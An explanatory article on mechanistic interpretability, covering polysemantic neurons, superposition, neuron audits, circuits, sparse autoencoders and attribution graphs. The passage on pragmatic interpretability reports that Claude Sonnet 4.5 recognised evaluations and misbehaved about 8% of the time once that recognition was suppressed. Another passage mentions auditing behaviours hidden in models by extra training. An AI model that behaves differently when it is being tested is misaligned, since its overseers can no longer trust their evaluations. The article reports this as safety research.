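Researchers can avoid some of this bias by examining every neuron in a network, or a random sample, instead of choosing behaviours that look easy to explain. When they first tried this on language models, most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped produce some of those results at OpenAI. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its evidence and that people can understand most neurons individually, even in very large models.

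### A neuron for cats and cars

The dispute goes back to InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that responded to dog heads. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*, an introduction to the circuits in that network. Some of the network's other neurons were just as easy to describe, such as those that responded to curves at a particular angle. But one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

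Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives what became the usual interpretation of a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, which is that it detected two unrelated features. As far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no feature that it could be detecting instead.

If that is right, an analyst who knows that the neuron responds to cats can't guess that it also responds to cars, or know when the list of things it responds to is complete. The neuron's activation also doesn't show which of these things is in the picture. The network has to get that from other neurons, so the analyst has to look at those too.

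### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network fits in extra features by letting their directions overlap. A small example stores three features, A, B and C, in two neurons. The directions are arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds up the arrows of whichever features are present, and the two coordinates of the total are the activations of the two neurons. (In this model, activations can be negative.) To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the products. When only A is present, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The −0.5 is interference, since B is absent and its reading ought to be zero. A ReLU on the readings removes it, so the network recovers a single feature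 perfectly. It does worse when several features are present at once:

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1, for example, rises with A and falls with either B or C.

The network could instead give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and we add up the squared errors in the readings. Ignoring C costs 1 whenever C is present, or p on average. Superposition costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages

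0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

If each feature appears 1% of the time, superposition gives an error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring C. If each appears half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5 respectively. Superposition therefore works better when features are rare, and most things that a photograph could show or a text could mention are rare.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training can find such arrangements. As *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts, they trained a small network to store 400 features using only 30 neurons. When the features were common, the network learned 30 of them, one per neuron, and left out the rest. As the features became rarer, it packed four into three neurons, then three into two, and eventually eight into three.

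That network could only overlap features or drop some, so it shows only that superposition is possible. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. An analyst could separate them completely by rotating the axes.

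### A census of GPT-2

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. The researchers then tested how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activations. By their most generous measure, Cammarata recalls, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, or roughly 5,200. Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result the same year when they graded the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the grader couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

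A low score could mean that the neuron had no clear role or that the person or model explaining it had failed to find one. Many researchers favored the first explanation and turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations in terms of a longer list of features. In the one-layer model, one such feature stood for the word "God", but the AI-written label for the neuron that contributed most to it was about accented Latin letters and HTML tags. Reading the neurons one by one therefore seemed unproductive.

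Other researchers kept studying neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse as the features from a sparse autoencoder, meaning that a similarly small number of them can account for a behaviour. They used this result to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

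### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata's essay begins by re-examining the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and the neuron's connections to other neurons, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news report. He concluded that the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards, which cat faces and the fronts of cars both contain. Fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes usually suppress it.

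The V shape is a better account than "cats and cars" because it also covers the foxes and the flames. But a person who looks for a shared property will usually find one, because any two objects have something in common. The V shape would be more convincing if the neuron did not activate for cars with rounded fronts.

*Zoom In* offered a second piece of evidence for superposition. A neuron for cars seemed to pass its information to a group of neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, where later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that nobody, to his knowledge, has published another. This correction matters more than the V shape, because storing a feature in superposition helps a network only if a later part retrieves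 it.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the most discouraging because researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design and the crude tools of the time. When he used a newer design, with the same training data and about the same number of parameters, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the new network as a ConvNeXt, whose improvements include connections that carry information past a layer unchanged.

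This comparison is probably the essay's best evidence. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, the neurons of a network with no more of them should have been just as hard to interpret. "Easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement, but the gap between almost no neurons and almost all of them is too large to result from slightly generous judging.

Cammarata also trained versions of the newer network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, not to combinations of unrelated things. A single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

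DeepTech深科技 describes a more extreme test, in which he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, replaced those that had detected curves at particular angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because curves are common in photographs and the theory predicts overlap only for rare features.

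### The audit of language models

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits, mainly of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in a model of this kind multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which has already gone through a smooth relative of ReLU. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a "pole" and can have its own role, so the audits count poles instead of whole neurons:

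| Estimated share of poles | What the audits found |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

He also cautions against taking these figures too literally, because they depend on how weak an activation the analyst still counts and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One tool also listed apparently unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but it used only the text before each activation, and the neuron was often active because the next word was "boat".

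Cammarata calls the process behind these offshoots recursive generalization. He describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, though watching it develop could show why it detects all three.

On this view, a neuron is readable if there is an understandable reason for what it groups together, even if no single concept covers the whole group. This standard is looser than the one early researchers used, which accounts for some of the rise from 1.7% to 90%. It is still useful, because an analyst who knows that neurons take on related functions rather than arbitrary ones has some idea where to look for the rest of a neuron's functions. The models, tools and criteria also changed between 2023 and 2026, so the two percentages don't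 show how much more readable neurons are than people thought.

### Agents that write and test descriptions

The audits would have taken people far too long, so Cammarata's team used AI agents, which are language models that can carry out a long task by themselves. In 2023, GPT-4 mostly summarised examples of what had activated a neuron. An agent can now also inspect the neuron's connections, run experiments and search for counterexamples to its own description.

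The team also tested the descriptions blind. One agent described a neuron, and a second agent, which had no access to the neuron, used the description to write new text that should activate it. In a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, the agents also wrote near misses, which were texts close in meaning that shouldn't activate the neuron. DeepTech深科技 reports that, for the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the intended texts activated the neuron strongly, while only 11% of the near misses activated it.

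The near misses make this test fairly demanding, because a vague description would produce many false positives. But a description can pass and still be incomplete. If an agent had described the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of cat faces, new pictures of cats would have activated it, pictures of most other animals might not have, and neither agent would have had any reason to try a picture of a car.

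### A working hypothesis and its critics

The essay is more tentative than its title suggests. Cammarata calls it "an informal research essay and working hypothesis", and it came out before the technical paper meant to support its figures for language models.

Some readers were enthusiastic anyway. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions one who called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. It also cites three researchers who were less impressed. Christopher Potts, who had defended interpretability research against sceptics a year earlier, considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the analysis of modular addition, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment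 Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

"Hunch" was a reasonable word for the claims about language models in October, when only preliminary estimates supported them. The word is less fair to the work on InceptionV1, where Cammarata had trained new networks to test the idea.

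Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose role someone can describe, while Hilton is referring to how much of a model's inner workings anyone understands, and his organisation has an unusually strict standard for understanding. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

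### Technical results since October

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations on each run of the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so the strongest 8% or so account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text. However, an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to a few unusual inputs, which are the edge cases that worried Hendrycks and his co-author.

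They then grouped each neuron's activations by its role in the surrounding circuit. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role connected with tornadoes. The paper is more cautious than the essay and states that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

In one of its easier tests of the agents' descriptions, a language model given a description could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is much easier to rule out than near misses because it seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject.

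Predicting whether a neuron is active also isn't enough to identify its role. For the first neuron of the exclusive-or network, the description "at least one input is on" would make this prediction with 100% accuracy, but patching ruled it out.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the description had to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. They disabled the neuron and put the predicted activations in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. That is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what matters about single neurons, but it doesn't show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, since the errors might cancel or build up.

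Shone and Dunlap, two Anthropic researchers who weren't part of the Goodfire team, looked at how neurons affect a model's output. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the list that represents the token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

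They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is some of the best support for Cammarata's view, because it comes from a different team using a different method. The result depends on looking at neurons' outputs. The "John" neuron does respond to unrelated subjects, as the early researchers observed.

Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact was spread across those neurons rather than stored in one place, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected. But the neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so people can read many of them.

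The labels also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that could detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to a model changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training.

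### What a full set of labels would leave out

Even if an agent correctly labelled every neuron in a language model, the labels wouldn't explain how the model answers a question. The "John" neuron helps produce the right name, but its label doesn't explain how the model gets from the fourth Gospel to its author. To explain that, an analyst would have to trace the signals that activate the neuron back to the question. Some of those signals come through attention heads, which don't consist of neurons and so wouldn't have labels.

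Nikankin and colleagues matched most of the neurons important for addition to simple rules, but that didn't settle whether the rules formed one procedure or a loose collection. The Alignment Research Center ran into the same problem on a much smaller scale with the five neurons it can describe in its 432-parameter network.

A description that works on typical text may also fail in unusual situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises both Goodfire texts but compares them with the original aims of interpretability research, which included explaining unexpected harmful behaviour and, ideally, predicting it. The blogger also notes that outsiders can't tell whether the results hold for the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

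Labels could make the rest of the analysis easier. If Cammarata is right, researchers can trace a computation through the model's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them. Each neuron they understand would also help them understand its neighbours. His team has already used agents to examine 100,000 attribution graphs, which map how a model's parts influence one another as it produces a particular output.

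## How much of a language model's computation has been traced

An attribution graph describes only part of what happens inside a model on a single prompt. Other methods cover one kind of sentence, or the activations in one layer. A figure such as "87% of performance" therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers and what the researchers assumed.

### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

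The best-known early circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from the output to find the attention heads responsible. The method they found has three main steps:

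1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has appeared before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
3. The "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. To measure its coverage, Wang and colleagues looked at how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". The gap averages 3.56 in the full model. When they replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with averages, the gap was about 3.1, or 87% of the original.

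This figure leaves out much of the computation. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the replaced heads still supplied everything about the sentence except which name to choose. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. The feed-forward layers also stayed in place. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task, and nobody had explained what they contributed.

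The account did predict a new kind of mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. Inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result is still decent evidence that the model does detect repeated names.

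### When other parts take over

Removing all the name movers reduced the gap between the two names by only 5%, rather than breaking the circuit as expected, because other heads began copying the name. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads, four of which had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

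Because of self-repair, removing a part of a model can understate what that part does. Its effect can also be understated if heads that push against the right answer, perhaps to prevent overconfidence, push less hard after the removal.

Self-repair also makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. If a model has two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with only one copy will reproduce the behaviour perfectly. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two got worse together. They couldn't test every combination, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly the whole original gap, so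 something outside the circuit affects the behaviour once those heads are gone.

This doesn't support holism much, because a backup head's role can be described in one sentence. But it means a coverage figure can depend heavily on which other parts of the model the researchers left running.

### Multiple choice in a much larger model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar methods on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Only the large model had this ability. When required to give a letter, it scored 68%, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

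Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward layers. On multiple-choice questions, 45 of these 5,200 parts accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter's score. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on six subjects, which the researchers had chosen because the model did well on them. They tried to explain only how the model turns the right answer into a letter, not how it finds that answer.

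The most interesting parts were heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it. Each head picks a letter by comparing a query from the end of the prompt with a key from each label. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce the queries and keys to three numbers each without harming performance. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron. But any four points fit into three dimensions, so this result mainly shows that the heads distinguish four labels and use little other information. It doesn't show which features of the labels the heads use to tell them apart.

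The researchers guessed that the heads used a label's position in the list, such as "second item". If so, the same three numbers should also work when the labels are random letters, such as O, E, B and P, but in that case the numbers recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads apparently use position to some extent, but also something specific to A, B, C and D. Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no real difference, so the account doesn't depend on every detail of the format.

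Finding the important parts of a very large model was therefore fairly easy, but describing what they do was harder. A description that seemed complete on ordinary exam questions proved incomplete when the labels changed.

### Sparse autoencoders and the part they miss

Whole heads and layers may be too coarse to have simple descriptions. A sparse autoencoder looks for smaller parts. It takes the list of activations x that a model produces for one token at one layer, and turns it into a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero. It then uses those features to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

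z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)
x̂ = W₂z + b

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the features in z)

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets how much this matters.

The second term in an autoencoder's loss makes its readings too small. In the two-neuron network that stored features A, B and C, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) when A and B are present. An autoencoder that has learned the three arrows can reproduce this exactly with A = 1 and B = 1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is then 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With A = 0.9 and B = 0.9, the loss falls to 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.19, so training shrinks the readings. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the second term and keeping only the k largest features for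 each token.

People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic also released a version of that model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Goedecke recalls in *AI interpretability is further along than I thought* that it wouldn't stop talking about the bridge. This shows that a feature can have the effect its label suggests, but it doesn't show how much of the model the features cover.

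Gao and colleagues measured that for GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's approximation and let the model carry on. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. By an older measure, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%:

score = (loss with activations at zero − loss with the approximation) / (loss with activations at zero − normal loss)

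Setting a whole layer to zero ruins a model, so even a poor approximation does well by comparison. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and the ruined model's loss were 12, an approximation with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%. The comparison with computing power is more informative, because small differences in loss separate good language models from much worse ones.

Some of the missing information may be noise. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of increasingly large autoencoders, the best fit levelled off above zero, as it would if activations contained some unstructured noise. But Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so not all of it is noise.

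Even a perfect autoencoder would describe only the information at one layer, not how earlier layers computed it or how later layers used it.

### A practical test of the features

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features help with a useful task, detecting prompts in which the user wants to cause harm. They compared the features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The hard part of the test was a set of prompts from new sources, with new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look bad.

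They had expected the features to do better on these prompts, because a detector that used a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by accidental patterns. The opposite happened:

- The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. This score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one.
- No single feature could even separate the training examples properly.
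- About 20 features together could separate them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts.
- Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

A probe given only the autoencoder's approximation also did worse on the new prompts, by 0.04 to 0.05. This result is the most relevant to coverage because it shows that the autoencoder discarded some of the model's information about harmful intent. The other results are harder to interpret, because the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the autoencoder's failure to find one would not be a flaw.

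The features were useful for finding a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues decided to put less effort into autoencoders, though they still considered them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

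### Replacing part of the model

Attribution graphs connect features from different layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it adds numbers and plans rhymes. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what the feed-forward layers compute, rather than copy activations at one point, and uses 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Substituting the transcoder for those layers gives a replacement model. Goedecke compares this to converting an MP3 into a much larger but simpler sound file.

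The replacement model often gives different answers from the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns, which determine where each head gets its information, from the original model's run. At each layer and token, they also add an error term:

original output = contributions of the active features + error

The error is the difference between the two sides. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

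Fixing the attention patterns makes the influences between features simple enough to add up, so the researchers can calculate how much of one feature's input comes from each earlier feature, the words of the prompt and the error terms. They keep the strongest influences, group similar features and draw the result as a graph.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This experiment used the original model, so it is good evidence that the middle step occurs there and is not something the replacement model added.

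Lindsey and colleagues found that, by their own judgement, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also chose the prompts themselves, and even the successful graphs showed only a small part of what the model was doing, so the result doesn't mean they had explained a quarter of the model.

The graphs don't explain the error terms or attention. A graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". Anthropic has since extended the method to attention, but the explanations are often complicated because many heads contribute.

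### Models trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train models that would be easier to trace. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

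They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed each part of the model outside the circuit at that part's average value over the training data. At the same level of task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the circuit and kept everything else, so the circuit was also necessary.

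The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and everything it does on this task is explained. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the input, where it determines the closing mark.

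A second circuit detects whether a list is inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, which distinguishes the two cases. In 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, less than one bracket gives in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

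These are some of the most complete explanations anyone has produced for a language model, but they cover very little of the model's computation. The researchers picked three tasks to explain by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 presumably matter for something else. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

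Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to compete with the best models.

One objection to this method is that it builds readable models and doesn't explain the ones people use. In response, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. The objection still mostly stands, because these experiments show that the ordinary model has a matching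 signal, but not that it computes or uses the signal in the same way.

### One weight at a time

When researchers study only simple tasks, they don't learn how readable the rest of a sparse model is. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers without first choosing a task. They deleted each weight and noted where the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then wrote short programs to describe those places, such as "the token is a number from this list", and the researchers kept the best one.

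To test a description on new text, they deleted the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and if restoring the weight only where the description did not apply undid at most 25%. They excluded descriptions that applied to more than half of all tokens, because "everywhere" would otherwise pass. The table shows how many weights passed reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

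| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that most affected the predictions passed. But 85% of the sampled weights in OpenAI's model failed, even though it was built to be readable. A passing description also explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. The low figures for ordinary models are weaker evidence, because single weights are probably the wrong parts to examine in a network with so many of them.

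### The ambitious and pragmatic camps

By late 2025, some leading researchers had stopped aiming for complete explanations. In September, the interviewer Rob Wiblin summed up Neel Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". On 1 December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems with whatever method works best.

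Their main example was a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, without tracing how the model recognised tests, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

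Google DeepMind gave several reasons for doubting that anyone would trace whole models soon. Autoencoders still had large errors, and self-repair made experimental results hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network was a smaller part of what people wanted to explain. The team suspected that networks have some clear structure behind their main behaviour, plus a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affects performance. They thought nearly all the successes so far had come from the clear part. If they are right, explanations will become much harder to find as more of a model is explained.

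Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding is still worth pursuing and that circuits have improved a great deal since 2022. The 2022 account of indirect objects needed over two dozen whole heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward layers. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer test is also harder, since it replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, not just over similar sentences. Gao grants that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the newer models were trained to be readable.

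Gao also concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests proposed so far. Gao sees this as a reason to work towards stricter tests gradually, and thinks it at least leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

The first commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was attainable, because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold in mind. The commenter argued that even someone who looked up only the details relevant to a given question could not be certain of the answer without showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it. Looser arguments could avoid the need for certainty, but the commenter had become less hopeful about those too, because self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer cause trouble in practice.

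This is a strong argument against guarantees but a weaker one against explanations in the ordinary sense, since a mechanic can explain why a car won't start without ruling out every other fault. The commenter also liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. The two camps disagree more about how researchers should spend their time than about how much of a model they have explained so far.

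### Words the model is ready to use

Work on large models continued in 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described early experiments with sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation instead of handling each token separately. Tigges and colleagues found that a model can do without most of its neuron activations on ordinary text, which would leave less to trace, though the remaining activations would still need to be explained.

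Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final activations, at the same token and later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. Given the activations h at some point in a new prompt, they calculate

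word scores = W · normalised(J · h)

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for each word. The highest scores show which words those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because it separates what the model is generally ready to say from what it happens to say in one context.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the high-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, the method showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does.

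The researchers also suppressed this part of the model's activity, which they call the J-space. The model still produced fluent text, understood its input and drew many simple inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. The J-space therefore seems very important for the behaviour people most want to explain.

It covers only a small share of the model's activity, though, and leaves out most of the features the model represents. The basic method also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third or so of the layers. The method can show that the model has detected a bug, but explaining how would still require tracing the computation through those earlier layers.

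## Testing whether an explanation is true

Tools for analysing networks nearly always produce something, such as a label for a neuron, a heatmap or a diagram of a circuit. The result can look convincing even if it has little to do with how the network works. Researchers can check for this by trying the tool on a system where they already know what it should find, such as a machine that people designed or a network that has learned nothing. They can also repeat the analysis on new data, or look for rival explanations that fit equally well.

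### A chip that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and built an accurate simulation of its 3,510 transistors, so they could record and change anything inside the simulated chip. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods.

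Engineers can explain this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards this description.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and any one of 186 stopped just one game. The transistors carry out small general steps, such as part of an addition, and one game happened to need a step that the others didn't. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

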